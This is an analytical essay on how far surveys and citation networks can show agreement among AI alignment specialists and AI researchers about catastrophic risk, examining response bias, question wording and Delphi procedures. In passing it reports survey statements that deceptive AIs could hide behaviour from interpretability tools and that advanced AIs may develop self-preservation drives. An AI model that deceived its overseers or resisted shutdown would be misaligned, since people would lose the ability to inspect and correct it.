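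Clarke and colleagues compare this disagreement with a hypothetical case in which respondents split into six equal camps, each certain of a different option. Every option would then have a mean of 16.7%, and the average distance from that mean would be 1/6 × 83.3 + 5/6 × 16.7 ≈ 28 percentage points. The actual figure for the *Superintelligence* scenario was 13 points, nearly half as much. Most respondents were also unsure of their own answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

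Specialists who agree that AI could cause an existential catastrophe may have different catastrophes in mind. The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the three scenarios in which AI systems pursue the wrong goals, the ones alignment research addresses. Someone mainly worried about war could agree that AI is an existential risk without accepting any of the severity claims debated in alignment.

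A more recent survey covers other disagreements. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) tries to get AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings, including animals. For its 2026 report *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?*, 14 researchers privately rated 14 statements on an 11-point scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). CaML then asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to vote on those statements and one more, and collected 1,444 votes, about 96 per statement.

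One statement was that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from mechanistic interpretability tools, which researchers use to examine a model's internal activity and work out what it is computing. Of the forum readers, 84% agreed, but the researchers' average rating was only +0.4, with a standard deviation of 2.6. The standard error of that average is 2.6/√14 ≈ 0.7, so the true average could easily be zero. Some panellists said that it would depend on details, such as how strongly training had pushed the model to hide things.

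The researchers were most divided over whether extra work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale) was more important than extra work on existential risks. Their answers had a standard deviation of 3.2, about the same as answers spread evenly over all 11 points of the scale (√((11² − 1)/12) ≈ 3.2). The forum readers were almost as divided, with a standard deviation of 3.1, over whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering.

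The panel leaned towards s-risk work (+1.2) and forum readers leaned against it (−1.2), but this difference probably reflects whom CaML invited. Howie Lempel commented that about five of the 14 panelists seemed to work mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, and that at least two more focused on suffering. CaML accepted this as fair. The community is small enough that the panel included both Cameron Berg, who had led AE Studio's survey, and Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, who sent his readers to the public version of the poll.

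### How specialists differ from other AI researchers

Specialists' estimates of the probability of catastrophe are closer to other researchers' than their reputation suggests. The 2020 survey's median of 10% matches the AI Impacts result for a similar question in its latest wave, and is twice the result in its earlier waves. The estimates from Bensinger's respondents differed more from other researchers' estimates.

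Field's survey is the best source for a direct comparison, because safety researchers, academics and people in industry all answered the same nine questions. The table gives their average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with the widest gaps between safety researchers and academics at the top. For the survey, Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

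| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | Safety minus academics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | −1.70 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | −1.64 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 | −1.32 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 | +1.17 |
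| Some AIs, now or in future, may have welfare that we should care about | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 | +1.00 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 | +0.76 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 | −0.52 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 | +0.36 |
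| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 | −0.15 |

The groups almost agree that advanced AIs will try to preserve themselves, which is the closest statement on the list to a claim that the problem exists. They differ most on how severe the problem is and how easy it is to fix, specifically whether the danger is overstated and whether people could simply switch off a misbehaving system.

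The table almost certainly includes only seven safety researchers, because all nine of their averages are whole numbers divided by seven (1.57 is 11/7 and 4.71 is 33/7). If one of them had answered "strongly agree" instead of "strongly disagree", the average would have moved by 0.57. One or two different answers could therefore erase or double a gap of 0.36, but could not account for a gap of 1.7. Most of the safety researchers in Field's sample came from a single fellowship in Cambridge, where he did the survey, so these seven may resemble each other more than they resemble safety researchers elsewhere.

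AI researchers outside alignment are also divided. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at the companies building the most advanced models, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. They were not alignment specialists as such, although some worked on closely related questions.

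Twenty of the 25 researchers in the study by Field and colleagues called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to this through steady improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. Field and colleagues make no claim about consensus. They recruited ten of the 25 through personal contacts and referrals and found others by searching for papers on the topic, so the results don't show how common these views are among AI researchers in general.

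The interviews are more useful for explaining why the two groups might not converge. Company researchers said their leaders encouraged discussion of these scenarios. A PhD student said an academic who raised them risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some participants also said strong believers tend to leave universities for the companies. If so, opinions in each group could become more uniform without anybody changing their mind.

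### Why agreement within a group is not closure

The variance of opinion in a community with several groups is the sum of the average variance within the groups and the variance between the groups' averages. Convergence within each group reduces only the first.

Suppose that everyone in each of Field's two groups, safety researchers and academics, gave their group's present average answer on whether catastrophic risks are overstated. On the five-point scale, those averages are 1.57 and 3.27. An indicator computed for either group alone, such as the entropy measure *H*, would then show perfect agreement. The two groups would still disagree as much as before, and in a community with equal numbers from both, the standard deviation would be 0.85, half the gap between the averages.

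Pooling the groups does not solve this, because the average then depends on how many people from each group the survey reaches. In Field's whole sample, the average answer to this question was 3.13, slightly on the "overstated" side, but only about one respondent in ten was a safety researcher. With equal numbers of safety researchers and academics, the average would have been 2.42, on the other side of the midpoint.

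If people join a field because they believe a risk exists, they may have agreed about it from the start, and by McMullin's test the group may never have had a controversy to close. Also, if researchers who stop believing in severe risk leave for other jobs, a survey of those who remain will find rising agreement even though the people who left still disagree.

A lack of open dispute between academics and safety researchers is also a poor sign that a question is closed. Many academics do not know the arguments, and those who do may have reasons to keep quiet about them. If so, the two groups rarely argue in public because the debate between them has hardly begun.

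### Almost nobody has asked twice

None of the specialist surveys described here asked the same people the same question twice, though CaML came close in 2026. In June, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026) asked forum readers about statements such as "Robust alignment requires alignment-relevant intervention during pretraining" in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*. At least four people who commented on those polls later sat on CaML's panel of 14, but the panel rated new statements.

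The only evidence of change over time in these surveys comes from respondents' memories. In the 2020 survey, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the *Superintelligence* scenario since their first year in the field, but people are not very good at remembering what they used to think. Clarke and colleagues note that respondents may also have come to give more weight to other scenarios without finding this one less plausible in itself.

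Comparing different surveys is risky, as the two from 2020 and 2021 show. Many of the same organisations took part in both, nine months apart. The median probability of catastrophe was 10% in the 2020 survey and 30% on Bensinger's 2021 question about AI systems not doing what people intended. The questions differed, so these numbers alone don't show that specialists had become much more worried. The 2020 question also covered war and misuse, so its answers should have been higher, if anything.

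The averages differ partly because of who replied. MIRI staff made up 5 of the 27 respondents who named an employer in Bensinger's survey, and 1 of 43 in the 2020 survey. Without those five, his average falls from 40% to about 35%. If respondents who named no employer are also excluded, it falls to 28%, against 23% in the 2020 survey. Even then, the medians remain far apart, at 26% and 10%. A commenter under the LessWrong copy of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, summarising the results for the Alignment Newsletter, took the disagreement over scenarios as another reason not to take Bensinger's results too seriously.

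Without repeated questions, nobody can tell whether specialists are converging on any of these claims, whether their views are moving towards or away from those of other AI researchers, or whether a change comes from persuasion or from new people joining the field. New people matter a lot because most of AE Studio's respondents could not have answered the surveys of 2020 and 2021. Only about 40% had been involved in alignment for two years or more.

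Surveying the same people again is particularly valuable in a small field, where researchers cannot simply recruit more respondents. If half of 75 specialists accept a claim, and a survey some years later reaches 75 different specialists, the standard error of the change is √(2 × 0.25/75), or about 8 percentage points, so even a real shift of 15 points might be indistinguishable from chance. If the same 75 people answer both times, with a correlation of 0.8 between their answers, the standard error drops to less than 4 points.

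Researchers rarely repeat surveys of alignment specialists, for understandable reasons. Clarke and colleagues said they would do many things differently if they ran their survey again, and CaML wants to tighten its wording, but improving a question makes the new answers harder to compare with the old ones. The meaning of some questions also depends on when they are asked. In 2024, AE Studio asked whether AGI would arrive within five years, which meant by 2029 but would mean by 2031 if the question were repeated in 2026. AE Studio has published its anonymised data, so another team could use the 2024 answers as a baseline, but it could not tell which new respondents had also answered the first time.

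## How much do selection and question wording distort the surveys?

Most of the researchers AI Impacts invites to its surveys don't reply. If their opinions differ from those of the people who do, the results have non-response bias, which a larger sample doesn't remove. Answers can also depend on how a question is worded or how its options are presented, which is called a framing effect. Either problem can make a group look more united than it is, or make its opinions seem to change when they haven't.

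### What the missing answers could hide

AI Impacts got replies from 15% of the researchers it contacted in 2023 and only 10% of those it contacted in 2024. Its *FAQ* gives a response rate of 4% for a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues.

Suppose a fraction *r* of the invited people reply, and a fraction *p* of those hold some view. People who replied and hold the view then make up *rp* of everyone invited. The other 1 − *r* never answered, and they might all reject the view or all hold it. With no further assumptions, the true share could be anywhere from

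*rp* to *rp* + (1 − *r*).

In 2023 about 47% of respondents put the risk of human extinction or a similar loss of power at 10% or more. Since 15% of those invited responded, the share among everyone invited could be as low as 7% (0.15 × 47%), if no nonrespondent would have given that answer, or as high as 92% (7% + 85%), if all of them would have. In 2024, when 51% of respondents gave that answer, the limits were 5% and 95%.

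The range is always 1 − *r* wide, where *r* is the response rate, however many people reply. O'Donovan and colleagues had about 4,250 respondents, 53% more than AI Impacts had in 2023, so chance affects their results less. But their range is 96 points wide, against 85 for AI Impacts. AI Impacts also objects that they chose whom to invite in a way outsiders cannot check, and that they apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys. AI Impacts is judging a rival survey, so its account may not be neutral.

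The ends of the range are very unlikely. For the true share in 2023 to be 7%, every worried researcher must have replied, along with only 9% of the others. It is more useful to guess how much keener one side was to reply. If the true share is *t* and people who hold the view are *k* times as likely to respond as people who don't, the survey will find

*p* = *kt* / (*kt* + 1 − *t*), which rearranges to *t* = *p* / (*p* + *k*(1 − *p*)).

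Here is what that gives when 40% of respondents hold the view and 15% of the invited people reply.

| *k* | True share | Response rate among holders | Response rate among others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 50% | 12% | 18% |
| 1 | 40% | 15% | 15% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 20% | 13% |
| 2 | 25% | 24% | 12% |
| 3 | 18% | 33% | 11% |

### The argument over AI Impacts' method

The fullest public exchange on this question took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, in the comments under AI Impacts' announcement of the 2023 survey results. One reader argued that unconcerned researchers may not have opened a survey on such a loaded topic, and that respondents were probably younger, less well paid and more often academics than the people who ignored the invitation. The reader added that leading medical journals want much higher response rates (*JAMA* asks for more than 60% and the *BMJ* for more than 65%).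 A computer science professor had also told the reader that the results didn't match the level of concern among colleagues. The reader concluded that the survey should hardly change anybody's estimate of what AI researchers think.

Katja Grace asked why the reader's impression of AI researchers should be less biased than the survey. It's a fair question, since friends in one field are a small sample with its own selection bias. Another commenter asked how large the survey's bias could be, and considered the case where concerned researchers were three times as likely to answer. A survey result of 40% would then imply a true figure of about 20% (18% by the exact formula). The commenter thought a factor of three, or even two, implausible for a survey whose invitation said it was about progress in AI. Response rates for groups such as academics and people in industry differed by a factor of about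 1.5 at most, and a bias of that size in either direction would put the true figure between roughly 30% and 50%.

Grace later set out a longer defence in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, starting with what people know when they decide whether to take part. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Extinction first comes up on the third page of questions, and only about 15% of people who look at the questions leave without answering any. Some invitees could still guess from the organisers' names that the survey would cover risk. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford University and MIRI, and every combination had a response rate of 8% to 9% before reminders. She admits that this was not a careful experiment, because she was also changing other parts of the invitation.

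Besides offering $50, the team announced the survey in advance and sent many reminders. Payment should attract people without strong feelings about the topic, so that opinions have less effect on who replies. The forum critic suggested inviting a random 4,000 people and offering each $100. Grace answered that the team had tried $100 the year before and that, if anything, fewer people responded. Even if the critic's plan had doubled the response rate to 30%, the range of possible results would still have been 70 points wide without assumptions about the people who didn't reply. But if the answers at 15% and 30% had matched, that would suggest that reluctant respondents think much like eager ones.

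Of the people who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the last page. Those who saw a question answered it 96% of the time on average. AI Impacts calculates that even if the least worried 5% had dropped out, and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped the question, the median estimate of the extinction risk would still have been 5%. This is a good answer to the complaint that sceptics gave up halfway, but it is much weaker evidence about people who never opened the survey. AI Impacts argues that if questions about extinction put people off, some should also have quit on reaching them. That is reasonable, but someone who has already spent ten minutes on the survey and expects $50 has reasons to continue that someone deleting the invitation email does not.

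For the 2023 wave, the team also looked up demographic details of many people who had not replied. Women responded at about 66% of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Only about a tenth of the people invited were women, so they would have made up 6.6% of respondents instead of 10%, and even a 20-point difference in opinion between women and men would move the overall figure by less than one point. People whose first degree was from Asia responded at 84% of the average rate. They gave higher estimates of the extinction risk, so their underrepresentation makes the published figures too low. This kind of comparison covers only characteristics that can be looked up, which do not include opinions.

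AI Impacts' best evidence comes from a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "very little" or "a little", meaning that the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most, the median estimate of extinction risk was also 5%. People who have barely considered a danger are unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey to publicise it. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given the subject "a great deal" of thought, and AI Impacts treats this as a rough upper limit on the share of safety researchers in the sample. If all of these respondents had put the risk at 10% or more, leaving them out would lower the share giving such an answer from 47% to 41%.

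So campaigners did not produce the 5% median. The reply is a weaker defence of the other figures, because the share of answers above 10% can change while the median stays at 5%. It also leaves open whether people who find the whole subject silly stay away. In 2024 AI Impacts added a link through which people could explain why they were declining. Only 12 of the thousands who did not take part used it, and two of them said they declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

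According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the survey team thinks its 2024 sample probably contains too few people from the companies building the most advanced models, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues from which it draws names. Reminders and payments can't correct this, because the missing researchers never get an invitation. Their absence could matter for some questions, since the company researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed were less sceptical than academics about explosive growth in AI capabilities. The size of the effect depends on how many such researchers are missing. To take invented numbers, if they were 10% of the field but 2% of the sample, and 70% of them held a view that 50% of everyone else held, the survey would find 50.4% support for that view instead of 52%.

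### Whether bias can create a trend

A biased survey can still measure change correctly if the bias stays the same. By the formula above, the true odds of holding a view (the share who hold it divided by the share who don't) are the observed odds divided by *k*. If *k* is the same in two waves, dividing one wave's odds by the other's cancels it.

The share of respondents who wanted more AI safety research rose from 49% in 2016 to 72% in 2024. If people who wanted more were twice as likely as others to reply in both years, the true shares were 32% and 56%, and the rise is about as large as the reported one. If they were as likely as others to reply in 2016 but twice as likely in 2024, the true share rose only from 49% to 56%. To remove the rise completely, their likelihood of replying relative to others would have had to grow by a factor of 2.7. That seems a lot, so the increase is probably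 real.

The doubling of the median extinction estimate between 2023 and 2024 does much worse on the same test. It came from a rise of only four percentage points in the share of respondents giving at least 10%, and a 17% increase in *k* would account for that whole rise. The response rate also fell by a third between the two surveys, and the companies' researchers were publishing less at the venues from which the survey draws its names. A small change in who replied is quite plausible under those conditions, so the doubled median is poor evidence that AI researchers became more worried during those fourteen months.

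### An audience that chose itself

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience of a public lecture at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he had written with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him. About 180 people attended. The audience answered the same anonymous questions before and after the event, and the paper reports results for the 89 people whose answers Kestin and Soares could match. The main question, adapted from AI Impacts, was about the probability of extinction or a similar loss of power. The median answer before the talk was in the 40–60% range, which the paper codes as 50%, while AI researchers had given a median of 5%.

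Of the people in the room, 129 completed the first survey, a response rate of about 72%, which is higher than *JAMA* and the *BMJ* ask for. The high rate did not prevent selection bias, because nearly all the selection had already happened when people decided to spend an evening on a talk with that title. A response rate is meaningful only relative to the group invited, and this group was already unusual.

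Wording accounts for some of the gap between 50% and 5%. Kestin and Soares told people to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, which AI Impacts had not done. They also had people choose from seven ranges, with only the lowest below 5%, whereas the AI researchers could type in any number. AI also advanced a great deal in the two years between the surveys, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge.

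A second question allows a cleaner comparison because an earlier poll used the same wording. Before the talk, 93% of the matched audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. If the audience came from a population like American voters and opinion had not moved since 2023, people who agreed were almost six times as likely as those who disagreed to end up in the sample (the ratio of the odds is 13.3 / 2.3). The forum commenter had found a factor of two implausible for AI Impacts, but the title on a poster at Harvard seems to have produced a factor of almost six.

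After the talk, the median rose to the 60–80% range. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their answer and two lowered it, but two people are too few to draw a conclusion from. The increase shows that a group's answers also depend on what its members have just heard.

### How a procedure can produce agreement

In February 2026 the organisers of an invitation-only summit on existential risk surveyed the people due to attend. The 59 who let the organisers publish their answers gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They agreed most clearly about priorities, with 43 of the 59 wanting people who work on existential risk to direct more resources towards the danger of humans using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state.

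One critic described how such an agreement could arise without anyone having settled the dispute. The organisers invite people partly for their shared ideas, send them memos in which some of the group's most influential members argue for a priority, poll them, and present the result as the view of "leaders and key thinkers". He thought the people invited represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

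An organiser accepted that an event about existential risk selects for people who take it seriously, but thought the critic overstated the influence of the memos. The organisers picked out a few memos at first but soon switched to ranking them by attendees' votes. Some of the early picks got fewer votes than others, while several memos on dangers from AI that obeys its users did very well. Many attendees had considered these questions long before. The organiser also thought it likely that many had completed the survey before reading any memos or seeing the full agenda, but admitted not having the full data.

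The reply answers the criticism of the memos better than the criticism of the invitations. Votes by attendees can't correct for who attended, and a memo may be popular because its readers already agreed with it. If the organisers had recorded when each person answered, they could check the effect of timing by comparing early answers with late ones. That comparison still wouldn't show the views of people they did not invite.

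Some researchers try to produce agreement, for good reasons. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions several times and see a summary of everyone's answers between rounds. This lets them correct misunderstandings and hear arguments without knowing which came from somebody famous. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds with 272 experts between September and November 2025. In the second and third rounds, the experts saw histograms of the previous answers and other people's anonymous reasons. Their own previous answers were already filled in, and they could keep or change them.

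Saeri and colleagues counted a rating on a five-point scale as a consensus if more than 60% of experts chose the median and at least 90% were within one point of it. Rounds of feedback could produce such a consensus even if nobody heard a new argument. Suppose the experts' opinions follow a bell curve centred on 3 with a standard deviation of one point, and that they round to the nearest whole number when they answer. About 38% choose 3 and 87% are within a point of it, so there is no consensus. Now suppose that after each of two rounds of feedback, everyone moves a quarter of the way towards the centre because it is uncomfortable to be the odd one out. The standard deviation falls to 0.75² ≈ 0.56, so 63% choose 3 and 99% are within a point of it, which meets both conditions.

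It is unclear whether this happened among the 272 experts. They read reasons as well as seeing histograms, so some may have changed their ratings because a colleague was right. Every round after the first included the feedback, and no comparison group rated the risks again without it, so it is hard to separate persuasion from conformity. Some disagreement clearly remained. Only 27% of the experts named weapons and cyberattacks among their top three concerns, and no other risk was named more often. They also disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were.

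Fifty-eight of the experts (21%) did not complete all three rounds. If people who feel they disagree with a group are more likely to leave it, agreement grows for that reason too. Saeri and colleagues could track invitations for only two of their four recruitment channels, where 163 of 826 people (20%) completed the survey. The other two channels were professional networks and a public form on which people nominated themselves, and neither has a response rate. Saeri and colleagues recognise that people who put themselves forward for a survey on AI risk may worry more than other experts do.

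A Delphi study comes close to what Beauchamp calls procedural closure, because the organisers fix the steps and the definition of agreement in advance. Anyone using its result as an indicator of closure would want to see the first-round answers, which come closest to what the experts thought before they saw each other's responses.

### When the question decides the date

AI Impacts uses two question formats to ask when AI will reach a milestone and assigns them to respondents at random, so its surveys show a framing effect clearly. It gives some respondents fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asks for years, and gives others fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and asks for probabilities.

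In 2023, respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI, the point at which machines beat human workers at every task, within 17 years when the question fixed the probabilities and within 34 years when it fixed the years. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in 2016 and 2022, with fixed years always producing later dates. The 17-year gap between the wordings is larger than the 13 years by which the combined date moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. The gap does not mean that wording caused this shift, because both surveys included both versions. Even the later 2023 estimate was earlier than the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years.

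The gap between two definitions of full automation is wider still. HLMI is about tasks, whereas "full automation of labor" exists when unaided machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Since an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do all tasks ought to be able to do all occupations as well. Respondents put the two events decades apart in every wave, as the dates for a 50% chance show. (Those for 2024 come from Portfolio.)

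| Wave | All tasks | All occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Grace and colleagues do not know why people give later dates when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks. One possible cause is that people who answer the question about occupations have just estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and have tried to think of a job that machines will take over last. Thinking about the hardest case may lead them to give a later date for all occupations. People who answer the question about tasks do not make these estimates first, and that question tells them to assume that science continues without major disruption. AI Impacts could test the first explanation by leaving out the list of jobs for a random half of the group.

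*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by the RAND research institute, treats the direction of change as robust across definitions, even though the dates themselves are not. The report compares only the latest waves available to it, and the direction is consistent from 2022 to 2023. Between 2016 and 2022, however, the forecast date for all tasks came forward by one year while the date for all occupations moved back by 28. Someone could have cited the same survey to argue that researchers were becoming more cautious about AI or that they were not.

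Wording also affects answers about extinction. Losing control of AI is one way for AI to cause extinction or a similar loss of power, so that outcome can't be more likely through loss of control than overall. Yet in 2023, respondents gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4% when the question named loss of control as the cause, against 5% and 16.2% when it asked about the general event. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a cause seems to have made the outcome easier to imagine. Because answers can rise when the event gets narrower, they are a shaky basis for saying how many researchers accept a severity claim.

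The answer format can have an even larger effect. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, one group read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those given as percentages. AI Impacts points out that researchers have observed this effect only once, and that people who had a tiny number in mind but felt obliged to type a whole percentage would type 0 or 1, which would not produce a median of 5%. The second point is a good argument that the 5% is not a rounding error. It doesn't settle which format gets closer to what people believe, and people may not have a fixed belief about a subject they have hardly considered.

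### Predicting the panel

In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute started a panel meant to question the same people every month for three years. The panel includes more than 300 experts, 60 "superforecasters" who did well in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public. Unlike AI Impacts, the Institute can therefore see whether individuals change their minds.

One early question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and independently develops new cures for cancer. The Institute first reported that the average expert gave this a 23% chance. A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum checked the wording and found that the Institute had instead asked what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality.

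The reader compared this to an election, where a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the votes does not mean a 55% chance of winning. Two panellists can both answer 23% but hold different beliefs. One may be certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, and so give it no chance of winning a majority. Another may think there is a 23% chance that everybody will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will, and report the average. The Institute corrected its report to state that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario.

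The mistake is easy to make, and it matters to anyone looking for signs that a dispute has closed. The original sentence described what experts thought would happen to AI, whereas the corrected one describes what they thought their colleagues would say about it. Institutes ask experts to predict their colleagues' opinions when no outside measurement can decide the answer, and then use the panel's later opinion as the result.

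Questions are simpler to word when they refer to an outside measurement. In a later wave, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* used a benchmark from METR, which tests how long a task AI systems can complete. Panellists forecast when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. The questions went out on 20 April 2026, and METR added a new Anthropic model to its results on 8 May, while the survey was still open. People who answered in the last days could have seen a result that earlier respondents had not.

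## Can citation networks show that a dispute has ended?

Surveys reach only the researchers who reply, and their answers depend on how the questions are worded. Reference lists avoid both problems. Anyone who publishes a research paper has to cite earlier work, whether or not they answer surveys. Reference lists also go back decades, so they can be used to reconstruct a baseline for a dispute even if no one ran a survey at the time.

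Shwed and Bearman (2010), in *The Temporal Structure of Scientific Consensus Formation*, used citations to work out when scientists had stopped contesting a claim. They wanted a method that does not depend on experts' opinions about what a literature has concluded. Their method relies on modularity, which measures how much more a network splits into separate clusters than would be expected by chance.

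### From a claim to a curve

The procedure starts with one contested proposition, such as that ultraviolet radiation causes cancer. To collect the papers on it, Shwed and Bearman searched for any that combined a word for sunlight, such as "solar" or "tanning", with a word for cancer, such as "melanoma". *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes* (adams and Light, 2015) describes this search and applies the method to a question before the US Supreme Court.

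To build a citation network, the researcher links two papers if one cites the other. The researcher builds a network for one period, then moves the period forward and builds the next. Adams and Light based the length of the period on the median age of the works that papers in the field cite, because new research builds its arguments mostly on literature from that span. If half the references in a field are to work less than five years old, each network covers about five years.

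Software looks for a way to group the papers in each network into clusters so that most citations stay inside a cluster. The researcher calculates the modularity of that grouping and plots it over time. Shwed and Bearman conclude that a consensus has formed when modularity falls to a low level and stays there.

The modularity of a grouping is

*Q* = the sum over all clusters of (*L*/*m* − (*d*/2*m*)²)

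where *m* is the number of links in the whole network, *L* is the number of links inside the cluster, and *d* is the sum of its members' links. A link inside the cluster adds two to *d*, one for each end. So *L*/*m* is the share of all links that fall inside the cluster. The other term is the share that would fall there by chance if every paper kept its number of links but the links joined papers at random. The network has 2*m* link ends, of which the cluster holds *d*, and a random link has both its ends in the cluster with probability (*d*/2*m*)².

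Suppose eight papers discuss whether long training against a reward model produces answers that people do not want. Four papers accept the claim and four doubt it. In each group, every paper cites all the earlier papers in its own group, which makes six links. If only one paper cites the other side, *m* is 13, and each group has *L* = 6 and *d* = 13. Then

*Q* = 2 × (6/13 − (13/26)²) ≈ 0.42.

If seven citations cross between the groups, *m* is 19 and each group has *d* = 19, while *L* is still 6. For the same grouping,

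*Q* = 2 × (6/19 − (19/38)²) ≈ 0.13.

The share of links inside the groups has fallen from 92% to 63%. Chance alone would put 50% there, so the second network has a *Q* of 0.13. Clustering software looks for the best grouping, so it might report a slightly higher value. *Clusters*, a set of lecture slides on the method, illustrates rivalry with a network that has a *Q* of 0.5 and consensus with one that has a *Q* of 0.05.

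### Cases with a known ending

Shwed and Bearman first tried the method on claims whose outcome they already knew. A summary of the project on Grantome, a database of research grants, mentions six that scientists now treat as facts, including that smoking causes cancer and that coffee does not. As consensus formed, the divisions within the network mattered less to its overall structure. They then applied the method to two questions that were still contested, whether mobile phones cause cancer and whether the MMR vaccine causes autism.

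In *Symmetry Is Beautiful*, Shwed and Bearman (2012) summarised three courses a literature can take. In a spiral pattern, researchers settle the first question quickly and move on to new ones that build on the answer, as in climate research. Modularity drops and stays low because the new papers keep citing a common core. In a cyclical pattern, researchers keep returning to the same question without settling it, as they did with smoking in the 1950s. In a flat pattern, they keep answering outside criticism that is irrelevant to the science, as with vaccines and autism.

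The dates of the most famous official reports turned out to be a poor guide to when modularity settled. The US Surgeon General's first report on smoking and cancer came before it settled, and the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change came well after.

All six outcomes were known beforehand, but adams and Light tested the method on a literature whose state was in dispute. When the Supreme Court was considering same-sex marriage in 2013, Justice Scalia said that sociologists disagreed considerably about whether growing up with same-sex parents harmed children. Professional associations told the court that research had found no difference. From a search that returned 21,369 publications, adams and Light analysed 19,430. Modularity was high until the mid-1980s, fell sharply until the mid-1990s and then stayed low, which is the spiral pattern.

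Their search also returned many irrelevant papers, such as studies of same-sex twins. They therefore repeated the analysis on three smaller sets of 523, 1,667 and 2,912 papers, which they built by following references outwards from the works cited in the legal briefs and in a statement in the journal *Pediatrics*. All three sets showed the same general pattern, but modularity fell later in the sets closest to the disputed question. A date read off such a curve is therefore likely to change with the search terms.

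The curve could not show what the researchers had agreed on, so Adams and Light read the most cited tenth of the papers at four points along it. Papers from around 1985 had mixed results, and by 2000 most of the prominent ones had found no disadvantage for the children. Adams and Light used the curve to choose which years to read, but a method meant to do without expert judgement still required someone to read the papers.

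Settled cases can show that modularity is usually low when scientists agree. To judge whether a dispute has ended, we also need to know how often modularity is low when they disagree. Suppose that 95% of settled disputes have low modularity and that a given dispute has a 50% chance of being settled before we measure it. If 10% of unsettled disputes also have low modularity, finding it raises that chance to 90% (0.95 / 1.05). If 60% of them do, it raises the chance only to 61% (0.95 / 1.55). These figures are invented, but there are several reasons to think that the real rate among unsettled disputes is not small.

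### What else makes modularity fall

The most serious problem for a young field is that modularity also falls when a research area forms. In *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas*, Nakajima, Sasaki and Aida (2026) followed three areas, none chosen because of a dispute. They used co-citation networks, which link two works whenever a third paper cites both, and left out each area's own papers, so each network maps the outside literature the area draws on.

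Among other areas, Nakajima and colleagues studied higher-order network science, which covers systems where three or more units interact at once. Its modularity fell from 0.820 for papers published before 2020 to 0.549 for later ones. The earlier papers mostly cited work in computer science and mathematics. In the later papers, physics made up a much larger share of the cited work, and neuroscience, biochemistry and the social sciences appeared. Nakajima and colleagues attribute the fall to previously separate communities joining, which did not require anyone to give up a position.

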